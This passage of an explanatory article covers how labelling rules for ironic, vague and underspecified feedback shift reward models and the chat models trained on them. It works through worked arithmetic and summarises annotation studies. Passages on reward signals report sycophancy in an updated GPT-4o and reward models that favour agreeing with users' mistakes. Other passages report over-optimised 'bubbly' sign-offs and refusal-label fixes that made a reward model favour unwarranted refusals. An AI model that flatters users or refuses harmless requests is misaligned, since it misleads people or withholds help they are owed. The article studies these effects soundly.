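# How labelling rules for ironic and vague text shape reward models

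## From comments and comparisons to a trained reward model

A reward model is a model, trained on human judgements, that scores the responses of another model. Developers of chatbots rely on reward models because people find it much easier to recognise a good answer than to write down a formula for one, and because nobody can afford to have people read every answer a chatbot produces in training. People judge a sample. The reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot then trains on the predictions. ("Preference model" is another name for the same thing.)

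Human judgements reach the reward model as labels, and a label holds far less information than the text it is based on. Somebody has to decide how to label an ironic or noncommittal remark. An annotation convention is a rule for labelling a kind of text, such as "read literally" or "mark vague text as unknown". These conventions affect the reward model's scores, and the scores affect what the chatbot writes.

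### The pipeline

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built the pipeline that later work on chatbots uses. Their data contained no text. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the clip that better fitted a short task description. A typical judgement took three to five seconds. One neural network learned a reward from these choices, while another trained to maximise the predicted reward and produced new clips for comparison. The researchers taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour.

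For a chatbot, the steps are much the same. A chat model writes responses to a prompt, and an annotator follows instructions to pick the better one or grade a single response. The developers store this judgment as a label, first combining the labels if several annotators judged the same item. They train the reward model so that its scores match the labels as closely as possible, then train the chat model to write responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

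The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements that people make "under instructions, cultural context, time pressure, and possible ambiguity". Training uses only the annotator's verdict and leaves out their doubts and reasons.

### Where somebody has to choose a reading

Sometimes the prompt is unclear. In an example from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one, and then objects that it should have been vegan. An annotator who compares a carbonara with a vegan dish before that objection has to guess which one the user wants. Comparing the responses may not reveal that the prompt is unclear. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), researchers sampled ten programs from a model for each of a set of unclear coding tasks. Depending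 on the model and benchmark, all ten programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, so an annotator comparing two of them would see only one interpretation of the task.

Sometimes the response under review is ironic. Suppose a user asks whether to keep passwords in a public spreadsheet and the chatbot replies, "Sure, and tape your house keys to the front door while you're at it." An annotator who reads this literally will mark it as dangerous advice, while one who recognizes the irony will mark it as a rude but sound warning.

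Sometimes the feedback itself needs interpreting. Users react to chatbots in their own words, and several groups now turn those reactions into training data. One method in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) has a model rewrite a response the user disliked, guided by the user's follow-up, and then pairs the rewrite with the original, labelling the rewrite as better. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had a language model sort users' follow-up messages by satisfaction and trained a reward model on about 186,000 of the resulting labels. The language model's prompt takes the place of written guidelines for annotators.

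Comments are worth this trouble because, when read correctly, they help models repair their answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and asked models to fix them with and without a simulated user comment. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with the comment and 42.7% without it; a large model fixed 95.6% and 86.3%. Comments also helped in real conversations, though there the automatic check for successful repairs agreed only weakly with human checkers. A language model acting as judge often failed to detect the benefit. When the large model had fixed the planted error only with the comment, the judge preferred the fixed answer just 54.6% of the time.

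Two invented comments make the difficulty concrete, and they cause trouble at every later stage of the pipeline:

> "Great, another ten-page answer. Just what I needed."

> "Hm, interesting."

Existing labelling schemes do not settle how to label either comment. *WildFeedback* (2024), another project that builds training data from users' reactions, defines "Praise" by positive words such as "excellent", counts friendly joking as satisfaction, and counts a mismatch over length as dissatisfaction. The ten-page comment fits all three descriptions. Peng and colleagues' labelling prompt gives "That's all I need." as an example of clear satisfaction, which is worded much like "Just what I needed." It also gives "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?" as an example of positive engagement, but "Hm, interesting." contains the adjective and no question.

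### Irony, vagueness and underspecification

Irony means saying one thing to convey another, often its opposite. Bosco, Anselma and colleagues warn in *Guidelines for the Annotation of Irony* that it can reverse the polarity of an opinion, so that positive words carry a negative meaning. They add that the contrast that reveals the irony sometimes lies outside the message. This is the case with the ten-page comment. It is a complaint if the user has already asked twice for something shorter, but sincere thanks if the user is a teacher who collects long handouts and has just requested one more. In both cases the writer knew what they meant, so there is a right reading, and an annotator who can see the earlier messages has a fair chance of finding it.

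Even a careful reader cannot tell from vague text what its writer thinks or wants. "Hm, interesting." could express curiosity, politeness or doubt. The writer may also be undecided, in which case there is no opinion for a better annotator to find.

An underspecified prompt is a request with several reasonable interpretations that call for different responses. The pasta request is underspecified because it leaves out the fact that decides between the dishes, even though its wording is plain and the user may know exactly what they want. It is often sensible to ask for clarification, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of disagreement among annotators, found that language models acting as judges can unduly penalise a chatbot for asking.

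These problems differ because a split among annotators means something different in each. If six people read the ten-page comment as a complaint and four as praise, one group has misread it. The 60% figure describes the annotators' uncertainty, not how annoyed the user was. If the same six and four split over "Hm, interesting.", there may be no mistake to find, and hiring a hundred more annotators would only measure their guesswork more precisely. A split over the pasta may reflect real differences in what people want to eat. *Diverging Preferences* attributes disagreement in preference data to opposing preferences like these rather than to simple noise.

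These categories can overlap. An annotator who sees the ten-page comment without its conversation may be unable to tell which reading is right. The comment is then nearly as bad for labelling as vague text, even though its writer could have quickly explained which reading was meant.

### From labels to rewards

A hard label records a single category for an item, such as "A is better". A soft label records a probability distribution over the categories, such as "A is better, with probability 0.6". Christiano and colleagues stored their comparisons in a form that covers both. Each label gives response A a probability μ and response B the remaining 1 − μ. Choosing A sets μ = 1, choosing B sets μ = 0, and a tie sets μ = 0.5. The researchers left out pairs that the annotator could not compare.

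Training also needs a link between rewards and choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Similarly, in chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the probability, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

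Call the gap g = r(A) − r(B). The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is

L(g) = −μ log σ(g) − (1 − μ) log(1 − σ(g))

and training adjusts the reward model to make the sum of these losses small. The slope of the loss has a simple form:

L′(g) = σ(g) − μ

Since σ(g) rises steadily from 0 to 1, for any μ strictly between 0 and 1 the slope is negative while σ(g) is below μ and positive once it is above. The loss therefore has a single minimum, where σ(g) = μ. Solving for g gives

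g = log(μ / (1 − μ))

The gap that minimises the loss is log 1.5, or about 0.41, for μ = 0.6 and log 9, or about 2.20, for μ = 0.9. Between the two, μ rises by half and the gap grows more than fivefold. At μ = 1 the loss has no minimum. It keeps falling as the gap widens, so only the other training data, the limits of the network and weight regularisation limit the gap. Ten hard labels from six annotators who choose A and four who choose B pull the gap towards the same 0.41 as a label of 0.6 from one hesitant person.

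Suppose developers turn the ten-page comment into a comparison between the long answer and a shorter rewrite. If they read the comment as a complaint with 90% confidence, the target is a reward gap of 2.20 in favour of the short answer. If they read it as praise, the target favours the long answer. In both cases, training fits the reward model to whichever μ the developers supply.

### Approval of a single response

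Most users see one response and react to it, or don't. For such data the logistic function applies to the reward itself:

P(approval of y) = σ(r(y))

The loss has the same form, but μ is replaced by s, which is 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. By the same algebra, if a kind of response is approved in a share p of cases, its best reward is log(p / (1 − p)). Unlike in comparisons, the level of the reward is now meaningful, because a reward of zero corresponds to approval half the time. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chat models in commercial use, gives this loss for user signals such as a thumbs-up.

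Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the same approach at Meta with heart reactions. Users left a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers raised the share of hearts to 10% in a training set of one million examples. They then trained a chat model on the resulting reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Its tone also became more "bubbly", and over-optimisation could produce sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In *expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI describes adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of its GPT-4o model, and lists this among several changes that may together have made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree and flatter. Neither case involves irony (Han and colleagues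 chose hearts partly because they are easy to interpret), but both suggest that a chat model can pick up the side effects of a signal along with its intended content.

Written comments need an extra step, because someone must convert the words into a value of s. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the feedback that developers observe from the user's true preference, which they cannot observe. For the ten-page comment, a literal rule, which labels the literal meaning of the words, gives s = 1. An intended-meaning rule, which labels what the annotator thinks the writer meant, gives s = 0 if the annotator notices the irony. For "Hm, interesting." there is little reason to choose either value.

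### Why a rule outweighs a slip

Annotators make mistakes under any rule. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which tests reward models on graded labels, distinguishes random label noise, where an annotator occasionally enters an arbitrary label, from systematic shift noise, where an annotator consistently applies the wrong threshold. A badly chosen annotation convention resembles systematic shift noise, except that every careful annotator makes the same error.

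In a hundred comments on ten-page answers, forty users approve and sixty disapprove, with fifteen of the sixty disapproving ironically. With correct labels, the approval rate is 0.40 and the best reward is −0.41. If annotators mislabel 15% of the comments at random, six approvals become disapprovals and nine disapprovals become approvals. The rate rises to 0.43 and the reward to −0.28, which is weaker but still negative, and a developer who knows the error rate can correct for it. Christiano and colleagues did something similar when they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If annotators instead follow a literal rule and otherwise make no mistakes, all fifteen ironic complaints become approvals, the rate rises to 0.55, and the reward is +0.20. Both cases contain fifteen wrong labels, but only the literal rule makes it look as if users like long answers. Collecting more comments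 under that rule would increase confidence in the wrong result.

The reward model cannot correct this by learning to spot irony, because in a set-up like that of Peng and colleagues it receives only the conversation up to the response, the response itself and the label, not the comment. Misread comments therefore lead to errors in how the model scores responses, concentrated on the kinds of response that people tend to answer with irony. Sincere praise may be too rare to outweigh these errors. Peng and colleagues found explicit positive feedback in only about 1% of a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages.

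Even a small shift of the labels in one direction can affect the trained chat model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate that if the preference probability shifts by δ in a fraction f of the labels, the overall probability moves by f × δ, however many labels there are. A move from 0.50 to 0.53 widens the fitted reward gap between two responses by about 0.12. If the chat model is then trained to the theoretical optimum, with a penalty of strength λ for departing from its starting point, the odds of the favoured response over its rival grow by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), which is more than threefold when λ = 0.1. Their paper is about annotators under psychological strain and offers a hypothesis with illustrative numbers and no measurements, but the same arithmetic applies to a labelling rule.

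The evidence is better for the last step, from rewards to behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used public reward models to score responses to users who held a mistaken belief. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, agreeing with the mistake got a higher average score than correcting it. When the researchers sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest score, increasing the number of samples made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

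Peng and colleagues give the clearest example of how few labels it takes to change a reward model. Users tend to complain when a chatbot declines a dangerous request, and a pipeline that takes the complaint at face value marks a correct refusal as a bad response. The researchers found and corrected about 572 such labels, roughly 0.3% of their data. On test prompts where refusing was right, their smaller reward model favoured the refusal 90.4% of the time with the correction and 28.5% without it. But on harmless prompts, which the chatbot ought to answer, the correction reduced accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0%. The corrected labels all favoured refusal, and they made the model favour refusals more in general, including unwarranted ones.

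## How much labelling instructions change labels and models

Annotators learn how to label mostly from written instructions, and no set of instructions covers every text. OpenAI's rules for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, are a well-documented early example. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. It asked the contractors to do their best to infer what the user wanted, and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. Under its instructions for the final evaluation, a helpful response also answers the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", does not assume context the user never gave, and asks for clarification if an instruction is too confusing.

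Under this rule, contractors were to judge unclear requests by their intended meaning, but could skip them. Each contractor still had to decide when a prompt was unclear enough to skip, and many unclear prompts stayed in the reward-model data, where contractors marked about 8% of prompts as ambiguous. The plainly worded pasta request would probably have stayed in without being marked ambiguous.

OpenAI's evaluation rules also usually put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness, unless one response was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject was not high-stakes. But while collecting the training labels, OpenAI had told contractors to put helpfulness first. The same two responses could therefore get opposite labels in training and evaluation, even if every labeller followed the instructions.

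The printed rules do not mention jokes or irony. A contractor labelling the sarcastic reply about the public password spreadsheet would find a rule against bad real-world advice and another in favour of kindness, but nothing on whether to read the reply literally. *WildFeedback*'s rule on friendly joking covers users' comments, not the chatbot's replies.

### What annotators decide for themselves

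*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) breaks preference labelling into steps. The annotator interprets the request, decides which principles apply, resolves any conflict between them, and then picks a response. Written principles such as "be helpful" mostly concern the later steps, but an annotator who misreads irony makes the mistake at the first step.

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much annotators decide for themselves. They took two public sets of human comparisons, Anthropic's and PKU-SafeRLHF, and had GPT-4o judge each pair of responses against each of 21 principles. In 15–20% of pairs the principles conflicted, so the annotator had to choose between them. Where the principles agreed on the better response, annotators still chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Reward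 models trained on those labels did the same in about 22% and 13% of cases, so they had picked up much of the annotators' behaviour.

Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, which overstates the evidence. The annotators did not work from those 21 principles, and Anthropic chose to "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful. GPT-4o also decided what each principle favoured. When it annotated Anthropic's data, it went against the agreed principles in under 1% of cases, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Part of the human annotators' rate is therefore probably just disagreement with GPT-4o.

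Buyl and colleagues observe that adding principles to a rulebook leaves fewer pairs without guidance but creates more conflicts between principles, while making principles narrower does the reverse. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends concrete rubrics with examples, because annotators who share values may still disagree about what "helpful" means.

Legal systems have the same trouble with vague statutes. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how agencies refine the rules and keep records explaining them, and how courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide behaviour. Chatbot training largely lacks equivalents. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotation projects don't usually record which guideline an annotator applied to which item. A developer who later regrets a literal rule therefore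 cannot look up the labels it affected and has to go through the comments again.

Annotators also have to interpret the instruction itself. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) describes a small pilot in which each student applied one instruction to 32 pairs of texts. The researchers wanted to know whether students would judge if the second text followed from the first, even when the instruction asked for something else. One instruction asked whether the second sentence was grammatically correct, and every sentence was. After answering "yes" to most of them, one student decided that grammar might also cover whether the statement fitted the passage, and began answering on that basis. Some students took their instructions literally, others read them more loosely, and others changed their reading as they went along.

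The pilot can't show how common such differences are, because one of its two conditions had only eight students and its instructions were designed to mislead. In the main experiment, which collected nearly 600 responses from online workers, people mostly did the task the instruction named, even when the instruction was misleading. Still, people told to "read literally" may not all understand it the same way.

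### One rule or many views

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that developers should decide whether they want annotators' own views. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies one written rule, which suits, for example, a company that needs a model to enforce its content policy. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, which suits a researcher who wants to know how opinions vary.

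Whether annotation is prescriptive or descriptive also determines how to interpret disagreement between annotators. Under a prescriptive rule, disagreement shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and either can be fixed. Under descriptive annotation, annotators may disagree because their opinions differ or because one of them made a mistake, and it's impossible to tell which from the labels alone.

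To see how much the instructions matter, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and agreed on 73.9% of pairwise judgements. Chance alone would have produced about 67%, so kappa was only 0.20. A second group had detailed guidelines and agreed on 93.7%, a kappa of 0.78. A third group was asked whether the posts met the criteria for hate speech but got only a short definition. Its kappa was 0.15, so only the detailed guidelines improved consistency here.

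This is good evidence that a written rule can change labels, at least on one task with one set of guidelines. It doesn't show that the rule was good, because twenty annotators who all read ironic complaints literally would also have a high kappa.

A prescriptive rule suits the ten-page comment because it has a right reading, while descriptive labels suit the pasta dishes if the developer wants to know how tastes differ. InstructGPT's instructions combined detailed rules with an appeal to "use your best judgment". Its training contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and it is hard to tell how much of their disagreement was error and how much was taste. Röttger and colleagues warn against mixing the approaches in this way, where the labels neither apply one standard consistently nor record a useful range of opinion.

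### Same definitions, different forms

Labels can change even when the written definitions don't. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 annotators in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All of them read the same tutorial, which included definitions and examples. The researchers randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the labelling form and collected three annotations of every tweet in each version.

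| Version | How the form asked | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

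The share of items labelled hate speech rose from 26.8% in version A to 33.5% in version D. A score fitted to those labels as log(p / (1 − p)), where p is that share, would rise by 0.32 because of the layout alone. Kern and colleagues suspect that some annotators in version A ticked one box and moved on, and that those in D and E got tired on the second pass, but the experiment could not separate these explanations.

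The researchers then trained a separate BERT model on each version's labels. BERT is an early language model, small by current standards. They trained on 2,250 tweets, tested on the other 750, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. On test labels pooled from all five versions, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to positive and negative cases, ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. Version A produced the weakest model for offensive language.

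The models also disagreed about individual tweets. Krippendorff's alpha is another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. It ranged between pairs of models from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech.

The form is less clearly the cause of these differences than of the shift in label shares. Different people labelled the tweets in each version, so the models would have differed somewhat anyway, and Kern and colleagues do not report how closely two models trained on the same version agree. The models also did not do best on test labels from their own form, as they should have if each had learned that form's standard. For hate speech, the models agreed with each other more than the majority labels from the five versions did, which had alphas of 0.48 to 0.60. Training seems to have averaged out much of the variation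 in the labels, but not all of it.

### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models to label data, as Peng and colleagues did for *WildReward*. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, therefore gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models, including GPT-5.4, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. They kept the definitions fixed and varied the task in three ways. A model gave its two labels separately, or together in either order; it saw one tweet or six at a time; and it either had to state its confidence or didn't. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each of the 12 resulting designs.

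When the design stayed the same, the models' labels agreed closely from run to run, with a median kappa of 0.91. Between designs, the median fell to 0.76. Random variation between runs explains little of that drop, because the 0.76 comes from comparing each design's majority label over three runs. A developer who checks a labelling prompt by running it twice will see agreement of around 0.91 and may never learn that labels differ more between designs.

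The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% for the same tweets, depending on the model and design. With 3,000 tweets, sampling error alone gives a margin of about 1.7 percentage points either way. When Reiter and colleagues included variation between runs, designs and models, the margin grew to 17.7 points and the variance was 110.6 times as large. For offensive language, the margin grew from 1.5 to 12.8 points and the variance was 76.7 times as large.

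Much of this variation comes from the choice of model. On average, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech, and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%. Showing six tweets at once raised the hate-speech share in three models and lowered it in four, so developers can't apply one standard correction to every model.

Human labels varied somewhat less across designs than language models' labels did. Reiter and colleagues compared human labels from the five earlier forms with language-model labels from the six designs that did not ask for confidence. The standard deviation of the hate-speech share across designs was 5.1 points for the language models and 2.7 for people, a ratio of 1.9. For offensive language the ratio was 1.4. The human and machine designs were not identical. The comparison also probably makes people look a little steadier than they are, because each human figure averages over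 about 180 annotators, whereas a language model is in effect one annotator who labels everything.

Tests on people don't predict how language models will label text. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive by 6.0 percentage points among people and raised it by 2.7 points among models.

Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence scores cannot replace a comparison of designs for finding unstable labels, but their figures suggest the scores are more useful than that implies. Stated confidence differed from the actual rate of agreement with another design by only about 5 to 6 percentage points on average. The gap was much wider for agreement with the human majority, at 11 points for hate speech and 16 for offensive language.

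The bigger problem is that the confidence scores also depend on the design. Showing six tweets at once lowered average confidence in the offensive-language labels by 6.6 points, and merely asking for a score raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points. Nor can the scores be used to predict which way the labels would move under another design, since a model can be 90% confident in nearly every label and still be systematically biased. Reiter and colleagues trained no models on these labels, so it remains unclear how much of the variation would carry over to a trained model.

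### From instructions to rewards

A few experiments measure how labelling instructions affect the trained model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested three ways of having people label comparisons for a reward model. When annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, the reward model scored 0.4 points higher than its starting version. Adding guidelines and notes on the task, such as how controversial it was, brought the gain to 1.1 points. When annotators could also consult search engines and strong language models, the gain was 3.2 points. The effect of the guidelines alone is uncertain because annotators received them together with the notes. The three set-ups also used different subsets of the data, and reward models trained on those subsets beforehand had already differed by up to 0.6 points.

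More guidance did not help when a language model did the labelling. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1-70B to label responses under six prompts and trained a chat model on each set of labels. The simplest prompt, which asked for a score for one response at a time, led to an average benchmark score of 43.45. The most elaborate, which gave detailed guidelines and asked for comparisons with explanations, led to 40.33.

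Most of that gap came from switching to comparisons, which lowered scores by about 2 points. General guidelines made almost no difference, and replacing them with detailed ones lowered scores by 0.9 points. Another language model wrote the detailed guidelines, so the result is weak evidence about rules a careful person might write. He and colleagues also used a training method that skips the separate reward model, so their scores measure the chat model directly.

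The closest test of a specific labelling rule used a simple driving game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people how a vehicle on a grid gains and loses points, then had them compare short stretches of driving. They trained one group to prefer the stretch that collected more points, and another to prefer the stretch that came closer to the best possible play. A control group learned neither rule. Each group had ten people, who each judged 50 pairs. Both kinds of training moved the labels significantly towards the rule taught.

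The researchers then fitted reward functions to the labels and checked how well a vehicle following those functions would drive. Labels based on the best possible play led to near-optimal driving more often than the control labels did. Labels based on points did comparatively poorly, even though the annotators had followed their rule. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed only the wording of the question, which had significant effects for some rules in some settings but not for others.

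No published experiment seems to have changed a rule about irony or vagueness and measured the reward model trained on the resulting labels. The hate-speech studies that vary the annotation form are an imperfect substitute, because a change of layout probably affects mostly borderline cases, whereas a literal rule makes annotators label every ironic complaint as approval. The literal rule could therefore have a larger effect, unless ironic complaints are too rare to matter much. A direct test would randomly assign annotators to groups that follow either a literal rule or an intended-meaning rule, give every group the same comments with their conversations, and train a reward model on each group's labels. Each rule would need at least two groups, to show how much reward models differ when the rule stays the same.

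## Reading ironic feedback literally

Under a literal rule, annotators don't have to guess what a stranger was thinking, and they can label the ten-page comment as praise without seeing the earlier conversation. They can work quickly, and a reviewer can check each label against the text. Even a program such as VADER, a widely used sentiment tool, can do the labelling. It scores text from a list of words with fixed ratings, costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same text the same score. Reading for intent is riskier, because outsiders often misjudge whether a writer is being sarcastic, as Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues found in *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* (2022).

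The drawback of reading ironic feedback literally is that the mistakes are mostly in the same direction, as in the earlier example of a hundred comments. How much they change a reward depends on how common ironic praise is.

### How ironic praise shifts a reward

Suppose 80% of the users who see a long-winded answer dislike it, and a quarter of them express this as ironic praise. True approval is 20%. Under a literal labelling rule, the ironic critics, another 20% of users, also count as satisfied, so recorded approval doubles to 40%. The fitted reward, log(p / (1 − p)), rises from −1.39 to −0.41.

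More generally, let p be the share of users who approve and q the share of critics who express themselves through ironic praise. Then

recorded approval = p + q(1 − p)

The reward turns positive when recorded approval passes one half, which happens when

q > (0.5 − p) / (1 − p)

For the long-winded answer, the threshold is 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5% of critics. Less irony is enough to change the sign when opinion is more evenly divided. For example, if 40% of users approve, one ironic critic in six is enough.

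Random mistakes partly cancel out. If annotators flip each label with probability e, whichever way it points, then

recorded approval = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

When e is below one half, the factor (1 − 2e) is positive, so random flips move recorded approval towards 50% but never past it. They therefore shrink a reward without reversing it. The table compares the two kinds of error for the long-winded answer.

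| Error rate (e or q) | Random flips: approval | Reward | Irony read literally: approval | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 | 20% | −1.39 |
| 25% | 35% | −0.62 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 37.5% | 42.5% | −0.30 | 50% | 0 |
| 45% | 47% | −0.12 | 56% | +0.24 |

At 25%, the literal annotators make 20 mistakes per hundred comments, compared with 25 for the careless ones, but they end up further from the truth.

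A chat model learns from differences between the rewards of possible responses to the same prompt, so the sign of a reward matters less than how it compares with the others. If every response attracted the same share of ironic critics, recorded approval would still rise with true approval, and a literal rule would preserve the ranking. The ranking can change when some responses attract more irony than others. Suppose a curt answer has 35% approval and its critics all complain plainly, giving it a reward of −0.62. The long-winded answer is less popular, but a literal rule gives it a reward of −0.41, so training favours it. This reversal happens with only a quarter of the long-winded answer's critics being ironic, well below the 37.5% needed to change the sign of its reward.

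A developer who knew q could recover the true approval rate by computing p = (recorded approval − q) / (1 − q), which here is 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. But literal labels contain no information about q. To estimate it, someone would have to read a sample of comments for their intended meaning, with a separate sample for each kind of response that might attract a different amount of irony.

### Which way irony runs

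The calculation assumes that every user comments, that annotators apply the literal rule without mistakes, and that every comment counts as either approval or disapproval. Most importantly, it assumes that ironic comments always use words of praise to express disapproval. Some do the opposite, as when a delighted user writes, "Terrible. Now I have no excuse for not finishing my essay." If such comments were as common as ironic praise, the two kinds of error would partly cancel out.

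SemEval, a series of competitions in language analysis, based its 2015 task on figurative language on the premise that ironic writers typically use affirmative words to convey something negative. The best counts come from SENTIPOLC, an Italian competition whose data include separate labels for what a tweet says literally and what it conveys overall. Barbieri, Basile and colleagues, in *Overview of the Evalita 2016 SENTIment POLarity Classification Task*, report how often each combination occurred. Their development set of 7,410 tweets includes 868 ironic ones:

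| Literal wording | Negative overall | Positive overall |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 239 | 62 |
| Negative | 225 | 22 |
| Neutral | 210 | 29 |
| Mixed | 71 | 10 |
| Total | 745 | 123 |

Complete reversals from positive words to a negative meaning outnumber those from negative words to a positive meaning by 239 to 22. In one of the 22, a tweeter complains of finding no dwarfs or dancing girls in Mario Monti's government and concludes that there must be some mistake.

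Only 32% of the ironic tweets with a negative meaning use purely positive words. Almost as many are negative when read literally, so a literal rule labels them correctly. A developer who finds that a quarter of critics are ironic should therefore set q below 25%, because q includes only critics whose words look like praise.

The same data give a rough estimate of q. Of the 2,543 tweets with a negative overall meaning, ironic or not, 239 (9.4%) use purely positive words. Of the 1,611 positive ones, 22 (1.4%) use purely negative words. At those rates, and if neutral and mixed wording caused no further errors, recorded approval of the long-winded answer would rise from 20% to about 27%, and its reward from −1.39 to −0.98. That error is substantial, but the reward stays well below zero. At average rates like these, a literal rule would give the wrong sign only to responses on which users were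 already almost evenly split.

These are tweets, many of them about Italian politics, and people may write differently to a chatbot. The average may also hide the variation that matters most. If people are ironic mostly about one fault, such as excessive length, q could be far above 9.4% for responses with that fault and close to zero for the rest, which is the pattern that distorts rankings.

### Software that misses sarcasm

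A project can end up with a literal rule without choosing one. If it labels comments with software that misses sarcasm, ironic complaints go into the data as praise.

Older sentiment classifiers had trouble with sarcasm. Abu Farha and colleagues cite significant drops in accuracy on sarcastic tweets in English and Arabic. In a 2014 competition, one system scored 76.5 out of 100 on ordinary tweets and 61.8 on sarcastic ones, though the sarcastic test contained only 124 phrases.

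A classifier's confidence scores also do little to identify text it handles poorly. *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026) tested a version of RoBERTa, a neural language model, adapted to judge sentiment in tweets. The model's average confidence was 0.741 on 867 sarcastic tweets and 0.770 on 2,601 others. Confidence varied far more from tweet to tweet than between the two groups, so a developer who discarded the low-confidence labels would keep most of the sarcastic tweets. The dataset does not include correct sentiment labels, so the experiment cannot show how often the confident answers were wrong.

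Language models have quickly become better at understanding sarcasm. In *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025), GPT-4 distinguished sarcastic comments from sincere ones with an accuracy of about 0.70 without any training examples. OpenAI's later o3 model matched or beat people on questions about short stories told sarcastically. GPT-4 had done noticeably worse on such stories than on neutral versions. Current models are newer than both, so GPT-4's score is a poor guide to what they can do.

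The kind of mistake a model makes may be more informative than its overall score. *Sarc7* (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models to label remarks as one of seven types of sarcasm or as not sarcastic. With most of its prompts, the models' most common mistake on deadpan remarks, and often on polite ones too, was to call them not sarcastic. The ten-page comment is both deadpan and polite. These models are also old now, and their most common mistake need not be frequent, but when a model misses this kind of sarcasm, the effect is the same as that of a literal rule.

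Language models can also err in the other direction. *SarcasTraps* (2026) tested hate-speech detection on Turkish posts. Smaller models trained for the task coped with new posts that weren't sarcastic but missed many hateful sarcastic ones. Large language models without task-specific training caught more of the hateful posts but also flagged many harmless ones, often sarcastic political criticism. Mistaking a joke about a minister for hate speech is a different error from taking sarcastic praise literally. Still, a developer cannot assume that a language model's mistakes on sarcasm are all in the same direction, as a literal rule's mostly are, and would need a sample of hand-labelled comments to find out.

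### Learning from a teacher's comments

Two experiments have compared literal reading with more interpretive reading for learning a reward. They show what a learner gains and loses by going beyond the literal meaning, though neither was about irony.

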